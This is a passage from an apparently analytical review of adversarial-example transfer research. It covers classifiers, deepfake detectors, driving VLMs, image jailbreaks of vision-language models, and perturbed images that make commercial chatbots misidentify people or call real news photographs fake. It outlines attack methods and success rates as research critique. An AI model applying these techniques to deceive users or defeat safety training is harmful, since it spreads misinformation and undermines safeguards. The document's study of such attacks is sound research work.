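But even nearly identical models sometimes made different mistakes. On one dataset, a single-step targeted attack made the target give a different wrong label from the source about 20% of the time. The two networks had the same design and initial weights, and differed only in random details of training, such as the order of the images. Larger perturbations produced more identical errors but did not reduce the number of different ones.

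Waseda and colleagues explain this by supposing that one image can carry fragile patterns for several labels, and that each model weights those patterns differently. To test this, they perturbed training pictures so that one model gave each picture one random label and a second model gave it another. This worked for more than 90% of the pictures in two of the collections. They then made two mislabelled training sets from the same perturbed pictures, one with each set of labels, and trained new networks on each.

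Of the 20 networks, 19 scored between 24.0% and 82.9% on ordinary test pictures, where guessing gives 10%. Both sets of patterns were therefore present in the same images. The remaining network scored 10.2%, which is too close to guessing to mean anything, although Waseda and colleagues count it as better. Training may have failed for that network, since another reached 71.0% on the same training set.

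The amended theory is harder to refute because it covers both outcomes. A stricter test would be to predict which wrong label the target network will give before running it. Waseda and colleagues do not claim that fragile patterns cause every error.

Their final experiment supports the theory less clearly than they suggest. They used ResNet-18 to perturb 5,000 images towards chosen labels and tested the images on VGG-16. They then repeated the attack against ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 together, expecting the perturbations to keep only patterns that both networks use.

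| Outcome (images out of 5,000) | One source | Two sources |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 not fooled | 414 | 1,988 |
| ResNet-18 fooled, VGG-16 correct | 3,910 | 1,954 |
| Both fooled, different wrong labels | 250 | 216 |
| Both fooled, same wrong label | 426 | 842 |

Cases where both networks gave the same wrong label almost doubled, as the theory predicts. Waseda and colleagues also report that cases where the networks gave different wrong labels fell from 250 to 216. But the second attack fooled ResNet-18 on far fewer images, and as a share of the images that fooled it, these cases rose from 5.5% to 7.2%. As a share of VGG-16's errors, they fell from 37% to 20%.

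Two networks can also make the same mistake because they share a runner-up label. An attack that merely weakens the correct label will often leave both with the same wrong answer, even if neither has detected a planted pattern. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, 2021) studied 289,244 perturbed images that transferred between seven networks. In 71% of cases, the wrong label was already among the target network's five most likely labels for the unperturbed picture. For pictures of dogs and their relatives, about 85% of the transferred errors were other labels from that group, compared with about 13% if the wrong label were random.

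Targeted attacks with random labels are better evidence for the theory, because the chosen label is seldom the runner-up. Waseda and colleagues also tested a set of aircraft photographs with 100 labels, where untargeted attacks often made both models predict the same wrong label. Targeted attacks did so less often, though still more than the 1% expected by chance. This is roughly what we would expect if both causes contributed.

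### Pictures that are easier to fool

Some transfer may depend more on the picture than on either model. If both models only just classify a photograph correctly, a small perturbation of almost any kind might make both get it wrong. The clearest examples are the fragile photographs mentioned earlier, which changed label under unoptimised noise.

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 pictures are fragile. An attack has an 80% chance of fooling any given model on each fragile picture and a 5% chance on each of the other 900, and its success on one model is independent of its success on another for any given picture. On average, the attack fools the source model on 80 fragile pictures and 45 others. About 66 of those 125 also fool the target, a transfer rate of 53%. That is more than four times the 12.5% of all pictures on which the attack fools the target, even though the models have nothing in common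 except which pictures are fragile.

A tester can check for this by comparing how often the target model errs on pictures of similar difficulty, judged, for example, by how confidently both models classified the originals. With a stronger attack that fools the source model on every picture, the transfer rate in this example would fall to 12.5%, because fragile pictures would no longer be overrepresented in the count.

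### Adversarially trained sources

Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fragile patterns, since relying on them leads to errors on the perturbed images it trains on. Yet Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found that adversarially trained models are good sources of perturbed images that fool other models, which suggests that not all transfer depends on fragile patterns.

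They adversarially trained 36 networks of different designs and used four of them, plus ordinary versions of those four, as sources. They used each source to perturb 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 16/255, then tested the perturbed images on eight larger adversarially trained networks and their eight ordinary versions. The figures below are the targets' average accuracy, so a lower number means a more successful attack.

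| Source models | Accuracy of adversarially trained targets | Accuracy of ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Comparisons are safest within a column, because the targets stay the same. Switching to adversarially trained sources lowered the accuracy of the ordinary targets by 6 points and that of the adversarially trained targets by 35.

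Comparing across a row is riskier because the adversarially trained targets probably started from a lower accuracy than the ordinary ones, and the table doesn't correct for it. Most of the adversarially trained networks that Awad and colleagues tested classify only 57% to 69% of unperturbed photographs correctly. Awad and colleagues rely on this comparison when they conclude that adversarially trained models are especially good at attacking one another, since accuracy is lower in the first column (13.2%) than in the second (26.6%).

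Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarially trained networks rely on larger, more meaningful parts of the image, which other networks also use. Their evidence is a set of maps showing which pixels most influenced a network's answer. On a picture of an ostrich, an adversarially trained DenseNet-121 responded to the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version responded more to feather texture and background. Maps for a handful of pictures are only suggestive evidence for this explanation.

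Another possible explanation is the smoothness that Demontis and colleagues linked to good sources, because adversarial training also tends to make a model's loss smoother. Comparing sources that are equally smooth but trained differently could separate the two explanations. Either way, the result limits the fragile-pattern theory, because models can also share a mistake when they share sensible features. The networks were trained with a budget of 2/255, and the attack was eight times as large, enough to disturb sturdier patterns as well.

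### Shared backbones, pretraining and data

Researchers noticed early that networks with similar designs share errors. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks in all 306 source-target pairs. Images made to fool the VGG networks transferred best, while errors from the newer designs of the time seemed to transfer mainly within the same family. But networks from one family often have more in common than their design, so we can't tell from this comparison which similarity matters.

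In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 deepfake detectors, which classify pictures of faces as authentic or manipulated. They trained one for every combination of six backbones (the standard networks on which detectors are built), two kinds of pretraining and five sets of manipulated training images, so that they could separate the effects of these factors. Pretraining is earlier training on another task, here either ImageNet classification or face recognition, that gives a network its starting weights.

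The researchers perturbed 2,000 manipulated images against each detector with a budget of 8/255, then tested them on all the other detectors. They counted only images that the detector being tested had classified correctly before the perturbation. One attack was AutoAttack, a standard set of methods. The other, CW-EOT, randomly rotates, shifts and rescales the image and adds noise at every step, so that the perturbation works under all these changes.

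| What the source and target share | Gain with AutoAttack | Gain with CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.3 points | 13.5 points |
| Pretraining | 9.4 points | 21.3 points |
| Training data | 3.2 points | 19.0 points |
| Broad family only (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 points | 7.1 points |

Each figure is the difference in success rate between pairs that share the factor and pairs that do not, with the other factors held fixed. These effects are large, since the average success rate across all pairs was 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for CW-EOT. Belonging to the same broad family had the smallest or nearly the smallest effect, which suggests that the older comparisons by family reflected something more specific than family.

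Shared starting weights can't be the main reason shared pretraining helps. In 750 of the 870 matched comparisons for pretraining, the source and target detectors have different backbones, so they can't have started from the same weights. They do share the pretraining task and its images, which the fragile-pattern theory would predict to help.

The two attacks also seem to exploit different kinds of similarity between detectors. Mamede and colleagues suggest that detectors with the same backbone respond similarly to small pixel changes, while detectors trained on the same data learn overlapping cues even when their backbones differ. They did not measure gradients or representations, so this remains a guess. They trained each detector only once, so some of the differences between individual detectors may be due to chance. A detector has only two possible answers, so two fooled detectors always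 give the same wrong one. The study therefore doesn't show whether the same pattern misled them.

Shared training data doesn't guarantee transfer either. Some detectors had trained on all four types of manipulation, including face editing, yet images made with the CW-EOT attack transferred between them and the face-editing detectors only 13% to 14% of the time. Transfer rates between the all-types detectors and the detectors for the other three types were 24% to 34%.

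Mamede and colleagues also measured how often at least one source would fool a given target if the attacker could try many. Even without sources that had the target's backbone or its full training data, this happened 64.5% of the time on average. That rate matters to anyone defending a detector, but it is weak evidence of shared mistakes because each image had 60 to 80 chances to fool the target, counting both attacks. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of working, 60 attempts would fool the target on about 70% of images.

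### Vision encoders in driving models

Vision-language models that share an encoder may also share its weaknesses. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) looked for this in three models that recommend driving actions: Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. In a driving simulator, they placed a conspicuous pattern on a bus shelter near a pedestrian crossing and another on a billboard beside a highway. They optimised each pattern, using about 6,000 queries, to make one model recommend something dangerous, then tested it on the other two.

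Here the transfer rate is the pattern's success rate on the target divided by its success rate on the source, so it can exceed 1. Fernandez and colleagues report average transfer rates of 0.815 at the crossing and 0.833 on the highway. They also report that patterns transfer more strongly between Dolphins and LeapVAD than from either to OmniDrive. They describe Dolphins and LeapVAD as using CLIP-based encoders, while OmniDrive's encoder comes from a related family called EVA.

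That grouping depends on an arithmetic error. At the crossing, the pattern made on LeapVAD succeeded 71.7% of the time on LeapVAD and 72.1% on OmniDrive, a transfer rate of 1.01. The published table lists 0.85, which comes from dividing 72.1% by the success rate of OmniDrive's own pattern on OmniDrive (84.4%). The highway table has the same error.

| Average transfer rate, both directions | Crossing, published | Crossing, corrected | Highway, published | Highway, corrected |
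|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins and LeapVAD | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| LeapVAD and OmniDrive | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Dolphins and OmniDrive | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| All pairs | 0.815 | 0.84 | 0.833 | 0.85 |

After the correction, the strongest pair is LeapVAD and OmniDrive, whose encoders supposedly belong to different groups. The overall rates are still high, but they include any unsafe recommendations the models would have made without a pattern in view. The patterns are also large and visible, so the small-change calculation doesn't apply to them. No two of the three models have the same encoder, so even a clean grouping could not have shown the effect of sharing one.

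## Why does an image that reliably fools one model often leave another unaffected?

Most images that a simple attack perturbs to fool one model don't fool a second. In the 2026 benchmark, when the plain iterative attack used ResNet-50 as its source, at least 92% of the images fooled ResNet-50 but not ViT. The usual explanation is that the perturbation overfits to the source model. A newer explanation, from 2025, is that two models can reach the same answers through different internal numbers, so a change that works on one model's numbers has little effect on the other's.

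### Overfitting to the source model

*Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (2019) compares making a perturbed image with training a network and then testing it on new pictures. The optimiser adjusts pixels instead of weights, the source model takes the place of the training pictures, and the target model takes the place of the test pictures. Using one source model therefore means fitting as many as 150,528 adjustable numbers to a single training example, so the result very likely depends on peculiarities of that model.

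This analogy can also explain why the one-step attack transfers better than the plain iterative one. According to *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018), the one-step attack underfits because it relies on a single gradient, which describes the source model's loss accurately only near the original image. The iterative attack follows the source model's loss at every step and can end at a peak that other networks don't have. A perturbation on a broad plateau should transfer better than one on a narrow peak, since a second network's loss will be highest somewhere slightly different. Wang and colleagues note that perturbations found in flat regions of the loss do tend to transfer better.

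Remedies from ordinary training also carry over. Resizing the image at random before each gradient calculation is the counterpart of training on varied copies of a picture, and adding source models is the counterpart of collecting more data. A small calculation shows when extra source models should help. Suppose every model's gradient has length 1 and is the sum of a part that all the models share and a private part, with the private parts perpendicular to the shared part and to one another. Let $q$ be the shared part's portion of the squared length. If a perturbation follows the average gradient of $k$ source models, its cosine with the gradient of a model outside the group is

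$$\cos\theta = \frac{q}{\sqrt{q + (1-q)/k}}.$$

The cosine is again the fraction of a direct attack's effect that survives the transfer.

| Shared part of the gradient, $q$ (invented figures) | 1 source | 8 sources | Very many sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.03 |

Averaging over several source models cancels what is specific to each one but doesn't increase what they share. If the models have very little in common, an image built to fool eight source models transfers almost as poorly as an image built to fool one.

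Transfer also depends on which single network is used as the source, even when the candidates differ only in their random weights. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) found noticeable differences between such sources after making 100 perturbed versions of each of 100 small pictures on each source and trying them all on 100 target models. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) reports that networks taken from partway through training were better sources than those used by earlier methods. It also found that testers got misleading estimates of a model's robustness by assuming that the most dangerous source was one with the same architecture and training procedure as the target.

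Smoothness explains part of this, as it did for the simple classifiers of Demontis and colleagues, but a smooth source is not enough. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) examines why networks adversarially trained on very small perturbations make better sources than ordinary ones, and attributes the effect to a trade-off between the smoothness of the source and the similarity of its gradients to the target's. If a smooth source's gradients differ too much from those of ordinary networks, images optimized to fool it would be poorly suited to fooling them.

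The overfitting explanation doesn't identify which model-specific details an attack relies on. *Consensus-Robust Transfer Attacks via Parameter and Representation Perturbations* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes poor transfer between classifiers to differences in their label boundaries and internal representations. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing explanations lack a mechanism at the level of representations. It proposes one based on superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and changing one disturbs others.

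### The same function in different coordinates

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, proposed a mechanism that they could state exactly. It begins by splitting a network into two stages. The first stage, $\phi$, turns an image $x$ into a representation of $H$ numbers. The second, called the readout, multiplies those numbers by $H$ weights $w$ and adds up the results to give a score:

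$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x).$$

Now build a second network from the first. Take any $H \times H$ matrix $Q$ that has an inverse, and set

$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^{T} w.$$

The matrix mixes the representation and the new readout undoes the mixing, so $\tilde w \cdot \tilde\phi(x) = w \cdot Q\,Q^{-1}\phi(x) = f(x)$. The two networks give the same score for every image, although their internal values may be very different.

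Adding a change $\delta$ to the image has the same effect on both networks, because $x + \delta$ is just another image. Adding $\delta$ to the representation instead changes the first network's score by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$. These are equal for every $\delta$ only if the readout vector $w$ satisfies $Q^{T}w = w$, which is not true of an arbitrary matrix $Q$.

Here is an example with two numbers in the representation, where $Q$ is a quarter turn.

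| Invented figures | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Representation of the original image | (3, 1) | (1, −3) |
| Readout weights | (2, 1) | (1, −2) |
| Score | 7 | 7 |
| Score after an image change that moves the first network's representation to (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Score after adding (−2, −1) directly to the representation | 2 | 7 |

The last two rows describe the same event inside the first network, since (3, 1) plus (−2, −1) is (1, 0). Only the change made through the image carries over.

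It is easy to make two networks that have different weights but give the same answers, by renumbering the units in a hidden layer of one and reordering the weights that connect to them to match. Gupta and colleagues wonder whether developers could scramble a model's weights in this way as a defence. By their own argument, this would not protect against perturbed images.

To estimate how much of a representation change usually survives, they let $Q$ be a random rotation or reflection. The most harmful change of a given length points along $w$, and the ratio of the second network's score change to the first's is then

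$$R = \frac{w \cdot Qw}{\lVert w \rVert^2},$$

the cosine of the angle between $w$ and a randomly turned copy of it. The average of $R$ is zero, and half the time the change pushes the second network's score the opposite way. The average size of $R$, ignoring its sign, is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$. For $H = 768$, the width of a common mid-sized vision transformer, that is 0.029, so about 3% of the effect remains. Their bound on large values puts the chance that even a fifth of the effect survives, in either direction, below one in two million.

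The average harm falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{H}$, so a representation four times as wide halves it. The chance that any fixed fraction of the harm survives falls exponentially with $H$. Gupta and colleagues overstate their result when they say that the magnitude of harm falls exponentially.

### Ten networks that differ only in their random seed

The proof concerns networks that compute an identical function, which separately trained networks never quite do. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures with ten labels. The networks differed only in their random seed, and each reached about 95% accuracy. The researchers took 20 pictures from one class and optimised a single change to all of them that made the source networks give one chosen wrong label. In some runs they applied the change to the pixels. In others they applied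 it to the numbers computed at layer 1, 5, 7 or 9 and ran the rest of the network from there.

Pixel changes worked about as often on the other networks as on the source, or slightly less often. Changes to the representation worked on the source but mostly failed on the others. Layer 1 was a partial exception, perhaps because representations have had little chance to diverge that early. A larger budget strengthened the attack on the source without improving transfer, and optimising against three, five or seven networks at once did not improve transfer either.

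This supports the mechanism under very favourable conditions. Pixel changes transfer most easily between models with identical designs and identical data. The budgets were also large, from 0.25 to 1.0. If those are fractions of the pixel range, the smallest is about eight times the common 8/255. Pixel changes often fail to transfer between different designs, as they did from ResNet-50 to ViT. The argument about $Q$ does not apply to that failure, because it assumes that the two functions agree on every image, including perturbed ones. ResNet-50 and ViT agree on most ordinary photographs but disagree on most of the perturbed ones. Overfitting remains the better explanation for that failure.

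Gupta and colleagues also tested language models by altering the numbers that represent the prompt. These changes almost never transferred between independently developed models, but they did transfer between 13 versions of one model that had received different amounts and kinds of further training. The average cosine similarity between two models' representations of the same text was above 0.9 for those 13 versions and below 0.05 for independent models.

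Their other measure of similarity, centred kernel alignment (CKA), did not separate the two groups as cleanly, and some independent pairs scored as high as 0.99. The theory would lead us to expect this, because CKA compares how a model's representations of many inputs relate to one another, and a rotation leaves those relations unchanged. Two networks linked by a random rotation would score a perfect 1, yet only about 3% of a representation change would transfer between them. Predicting this kind of transfer therefore requires a measure that is sensitive to rotation.

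### Images meant to change what a VLM does

Gupta and colleagues developed the theory to explain a negative result reported by Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. Schaeffer's team tested more than 40 open VLMs, 18 of which they built themselves. They optimised images to jailbreak a VLM, that is, to override its safety training. The images always worked on the model they were optimised on, but across 30 source models tried one at a time, almost nothing transferred to any other VLM.

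An image optimised against one model was no more likely to affect a target that shared its vision encoder or language model than a target that shared neither. This is evidence against the idea that a common encoder is enough to make failures transfer. Optimising an image against eight varied VLMs together did not help either. The image changed the behaviour of all eight, but of no model outside the group.

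Schaeffer and colleagues then tested for transfer where it should be easiest, between VLMs that started with the same encoder, language model and connector weights and differed in one detail of later training. Another model scored the answers for the unwanted behaviour, and the attacked VLM's score was about 87.5%.

| Difference between the attacked VLM and the target | Target's score without the image | Target's score with the image |
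|---|---|---|
| Target also trained on extra data | About 15% | 40% to 60% |
| Target trained for three passes through the data instead of one | About 30% | About 40% |
| Target's connector trained alone first, then together with the language model | | No transfer |

If the attacked model started from the same score as the target, between a third and three fifths of the effect remained after the extra data, and about a sixth remained after the extra passes. Transfer also declined steadily during training. These differences are small compared with those between commercial models, which different companies train on different data.

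Ensembles finally helped when every member closely resembled the target. Schaeffer and colleagues took nine such VLMs, optimised images against one, two or eight of them, and tested the images on one they had left out. Transfer improved with each increase, and with eight sources the images worked almost as well as a direct attack on the target. The VLM whose connector had first been trained alone was again unaffected. The pattern resembles the earlier calculation, in which extra sources help only if the models already share something. But Schaeffer and colleagues defined "highly similar" only by how they had built the models, so nobody can use the result to predict which pairs are similar enough. They claim only that serious efforts mostly failed to find transferable images, not that none exist.

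They suggest that the optimiser has too much freedom. Their images have 512 × 512 × 3 values with 256 possible levels each, which allows about $10^{1,900,000}$ different images. A string of 20 text tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 allows only about $10^{104}$ possibilities, and such strings sometimes transfer between language models. Changing the behaviour of eight VLMs took no more optimisation steps than changing one, as expected if the optimiser has more freedom than it needs. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports the related symptom that behaviour-changing images quickly lose their effect when their pixels change slightly.

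Freedom in choosing the image can't fully explain why some failures don't transfer, though. In the 2026 benchmark, the perturbation budget allowed more than $10^{228,000}$ versions of a photograph, yet images produced by OPS, the benchmark's best method, fooled ViT 90.6% of the time. Transfer must therefore depend partly on the optimiser's objective.

### Whether a picture counts as an input

Gupta and colleagues explain the lack of transfer by treating an image as a change to a VLM's representation. Text reaches every language model in the same form, as words. An image reaches it as a string of numbers from the connector, which each developer trains separately. A later version of the work, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, says that images pass through "model-specific, unaligned continuous projectors", so a change made for one model should have little effect on another.

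They checked this by comparing VLMs' representations of 100 ordinary pictures at three points. Just after the connector, no two VLMs had similar representations. At the last layer of the language model, VLMs built on the same language model had similar ones. This fits the finding that initialising the connector differently was enough to stop transfer completely. Gupta and colleagues optimised text strings, rather than images, against pairs of VLMs and tried them on 14 others. By contrast, some of these strings worked as well on the new models as on the original pair, though success ranged from 0% to 100% across the new models.

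The argument's weak point is the word "input". Two VLMs receive the same pixels, just as two classifiers do. If they computed the same function of those pixels, the proof would predict perfect transfer even if their connectors were very different. The prediction that images will fail to transfer between VLMs therefore comes from an analogy, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, and not from the proof. The analogy is that, from the language model's side of the connector, a picture resembles a direct alteration of the model's internal activity.

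In one of their experiments, they optimised a change to the connector's output, using only the language model that follows, and the change did transfer to other VLMs, even though this was where they had measured the least similarity. They conclude that the connector blocks transfer and that the language models behind it are well enough aligned to permit it. If the VLMs share a language model, a simpler description is that the connector's output is that language model's input, and the same input has the same effect.

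The account is best read as a claim about which parts of two VLMs agree. Their language models may respond alike to the same numbers, but their encoders and connectors turn an unusual image into different numbers. An optimiser that works through the whole chain is still overfitting, and this account suggests that it overfits to details of one connector. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation, and that they tested only VLMs with a separate encoder and connector. They note that a 2024 study by Javier Rando and others found poor transfer between early-fusion models too, which have no such connector, but they can only guess that the cause is similar.

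### Changing what a model sees and changing what it does

Some perturbed images transfer between VLMs with different connectors, which we would not expect if perturbing an image were like changing a model's private representation. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) perturbed images using public CLIP encoders, and several closed commercial VLMs then misidentified what the images showed.

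Zhang and colleagues reconcile the two findings by distinguishing images that change what a model perceives from images that change how it behaves. Their images make a VLM perceive the wrong thing, and it then answers honestly about what it perceives. Citing earlier work, they hold that such perturbations transfer because they act on low-level visual representations that different architectures share, whereas images that change behaviour transfer unreliably.

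The mathematics of Gupta and colleagues gives this idea some support, although they don't use it this way. Suppose that a perturbed photograph $x'$ of a cat has nearly the same representation in the source encoder as an ordinary photograph $y$ of a dog, so that $\phi(x') \approx \phi(y)$. If a second encoder is $Q^{-1}\phi$, then

$$\tilde\phi(x') = Q^{-1}\phi(x') \approx Q^{-1}\phi(y) = \tilde\phi(y).$$

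The second encoder also confuses the cat with the dog, even when its output looks entirely different from the first encoder's. The second VLM's connector and language model have learned to describe ordinary dogs, so it will report a dog.

An image that changes a model's behaviour can have a representation unlike that of any ordinary picture, and developers train connectors only on ordinary pictures. Two VLMs that agree about every picture of a dog may therefore treat that representation quite differently. On this view, a perturbation transfers when it moves an image's representation from one familiar region to another, and fails to transfer when it relies on a region that one model happens to handle badly.

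The weak step is the assumption that the same $Q$ relates the two encoders on both ordinary and perturbed images. Researchers have measured similarity on ordinary pictures, such as the 100 that Gupta and colleagues used. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) casts doubt on the assumption by showing that different vision encoders rely on different regions of the same image, with one spreading its attention widely and another concentrating on a few patches. A perturbation that fools one encoder may therefore fall in regions that barely affect the other. The same work compared the 20% of each image that an existing encoder attack altered most with the 20% most relevant to the image's description. The overlap, as a share of the combined area, was 0.13, compared with about 0.11 for two random selections of that size. The attack therefore had little to do with the content that several models would be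 expected to share.

Zhang and colleagues say that their results confirm the pattern, but they tested only images that change perception, so the other half of the contrast rests on earlier studies of different models. They also can't show that the closed models share a coding with CLIP, because those models' encoders are not public. They acknowledge that even small perturbations made on CLIP models tend to contain faint visible features, which may be part of the reason they transfer. If the perturbation partly draws the wrong object into the picture, a model could detect that object without sharing any quirk of CLIP's, and transfer would be evidence more about the picture than about the encoders.

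Comparing images that change what a model perceives with images that change what it does also mixes in other differences. Gupta and colleagues point out that the images that transferred between VLMs in earlier work either carried recognisable content, provoked a looser kind of bad output, or aimed at one particular answer. The images in the negative study had to meet the much stricter demand of working for many different requests at once. Gupta and colleagues say it is unclear which of these differences determines whether an image transfers. A fair test, which none of these studies ran, would use the same open VLMs and the same budget throughout, and would vary separately whether an image changes perception or behaviour and whether it must work for one question or many.

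Model size may matter too. Gupta and colleagues cite the platonic representation hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that the representations of larger models are converging, and suggest that changes to representations might eventually transfer widely. But the work behind that proposal measures whether two models place the same things near each other, and this measure, like CKA, ignores rotation. Convergence of that kind would make it easier for one perturbed image to mislead several models about what it shows, but it would not by itself make behaviour-changing images transfer if those depend on coordinates specific to each model.

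## Do images perturbed on open models fool closed commercial models?

Images perturbed on open models often fool closed commercial models when the aim is to change how the model describes the image. Images optimised to change how a VLM behaves seldom transfer, even between open models.

Outsiders can send images to a closed model and read its answers but can't calculate gradients on it, so researchers perturb images using public models and submit them to the closed one. The source models in these tests are mostly encoders, which don't answer questions, so there is no set of source failures from which to calculate strict transfer rates. The figures below are attack success rates on the target.

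### Clarifai and the first chatbots with image input

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested Clarifai, a company that sells image labelling. Nicolas Papernot and others had already fooled services hosted by Amazon, Google and MetaMind, but they had trained their source model on labels from the service they were attacking. Liu and colleagues did not query Clarifai to train theirs, and knew nothing about its model or training data. They first submitted 100 ImageNet photographs and judged all the returned labels correct. They then submitted versions altered to make a model predict a chosen wrong label. Clarifai returned labels unrelated to the true content for 57% of the images made on one network, VGG-16, and 76% of those made on four networks together. The labels were close to the chosen one for 2% and 18% of the images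 respectively. For example, Clarifai labelled a photograph of rose hips "Buddha", "gold" and "temple" when the chosen label was "stupa", a Buddhist monument.

These perturbations were probably large. The typical change in the untargeted images was about 23 of the 255 steps, whereas a budget of 16/255 allows no value to change by more than 16. Random noise of that typical size made the open networks err on up to a third of the same photographs. The study doesn't report a noise test on Clarifai, so some of the 57% may be due to the size of the changes and have nothing to do with VGG-16. Size is a weaker explanation for the labels close to the chosen one.

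Seven years later, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, tested chatbots that had just begun to accept images. They perturbed 100 photographs with a budget of 16/255, moving each photograph's representation in three public encoders as far as possible from the original. They counted an answer as wrong only if it misidentified the main object.

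| Chatbot | Wrong on original photographs | Wrong on perturbed ones | Refused perturbed ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | 0% | 22% | 5% |
| Bing Chat | 2% | 26% | 30% |
| GPT-4V | 0% | 45% | 0% |
| ERNIE Bot | 4% | 86% | 0% |

The first column shows that ordinary errors explain almost none of the second. Bing Chat rejected 30 of the images after detecting noise in them (last column), and its error rate on the 70 it accepted was about 37%.

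Dong and colleagues also optimised images on entire open VLMs to make the models output a particular sentence, but these images fooled Bard only 10% of the time. They suggest that Bard's encoder resembles public encoders more than its language model resembles the much smaller open language models. In a side test on 20 photographs, no single encoder produced more than one image that fooled Bard, while all three together produced four. The numbers are tiny, but they fit the larger studies in which adding source models helped.

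### Models of 2025

Success rates then rose steeply, with M-Attack (2025) passing 90% on GPT-4o. M-Attack matches small crops of the perturbed image to crops of a picture of something else. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) refined the method in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* and tested the result on several commercial models. They drew 100 random pairs of photographs, perturbed one of each pair towards the other with a budget of 16/255, and checked whether each model's answer matched the content of the second photograph.

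| Model | Judged a success | Answer contained every keyword |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 40% |
| o3 | 98% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 22% |
| Claude 3.7 | 67% | 11% |

The two columns differ so much because they measure different things. For the first column, another language model scored how well the answer matched the second photograph, with a threshold of 0.3. The second column requires every keyword that people had assigned to that photograph. An answer that mentions a dog on a beach might count as a success in the first column even if the photograph showed a dog chasing a ball on a beach. The perturbation clearly changed what the model reports, but "99%" doesn't mean that GPT-4o described the second photograph accurately 99 times out of 100.

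These rates are also somewhat tuned, because Zhao and colleagues tried several sets of source encoders on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept the set that did best across the three. They did not use o3 in that selection. Its answers sometimes mentioned suspicious artefacts in the image but still described the wrong content.

### Eight news photographs

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues published the most detailed study of how such errors could affect users. They used an old, simple method that perturbs images in small repeated steps against a group of public CLIP encoders, because they wanted a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. Most of their tests used a perturbation budget of 8/255, half that of the studies above.

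One experiment used eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 landing, the September 11 attacks, the assassination of John F. Kennedy and the surrender of Japan. CLIP encodes text as well as pictures, so an optimiser can alter a photograph to bring its encoding closer to that of a phrase, in this case "fake news". Zhang and colleagues then asked each model five times whether each photograph was authentic, which gave 40 answers per model.

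In a second experiment, they took photographs of ten public figures and perturbed each one towards each of the other nine, which gave 90 images. They asked each model who was in the picture.

| Model | Called the event fake | Failed to name the right person | Named the chosen wrong person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100% | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not tested | 84.4% | 22.2% |
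| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 95.6% | 54.4% |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5% | refuses | refuses |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 95.6% | 35.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 87.8% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | refuses | refuses |

The list of closed models includes Llama 4 Maverick, although Meta publishes its weights. Zhang and colleagues write that the news photographs fooled every model except Claude in most cases, but their table shows that Qwen called the event fake in 19 of 40 answers, just under half.

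The forty answers are weaker evidence than their number suggests because they cover only eight photographs. They also varied between trials. For seven of the eight photographs, every model called the event fake in at least one of the five trials. Claude did so only 15 times in total, so its answer must have changed between trials on at least five photographs, although the image and the question stayed the same. Testing each photograph once on Claude could have given a much higher or lower rate.

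The study gives no rate for the original photographs. The models would probably identify a famous picture of the moon landing as real, but a cautious model might call some of the others unverifiable. GPT-4o-mini, which sorted the answers automatically, might then count a few of those as "fake".

A bigger problem is that the perturbed photographs really had been altered. Zhang and colleagues present as a success a ChatGPT answer that describes the picture as "appears altered / synthetic". The model may have picked up the idea of "fake news" from the perturbation, or it may have detected the noise. Another of their tests shows that models can detect it. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 an AI-generated picture of a woman beside a copy perturbed towards a man, and Claude described two people of different genders. When asked which picture had been manipulated, Claude correctly chose the perturbed one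 because of its visible noise, and so did Grok 4.2 and ChatGPT.

The news experiment therefore mixes a wrong perception with a partly correct suspicion. Perturbing the same photographs towards an unrelated phrase, within the same budget, would separate the two effects. If the models still answered "fake", the original phrase would not be the cause.

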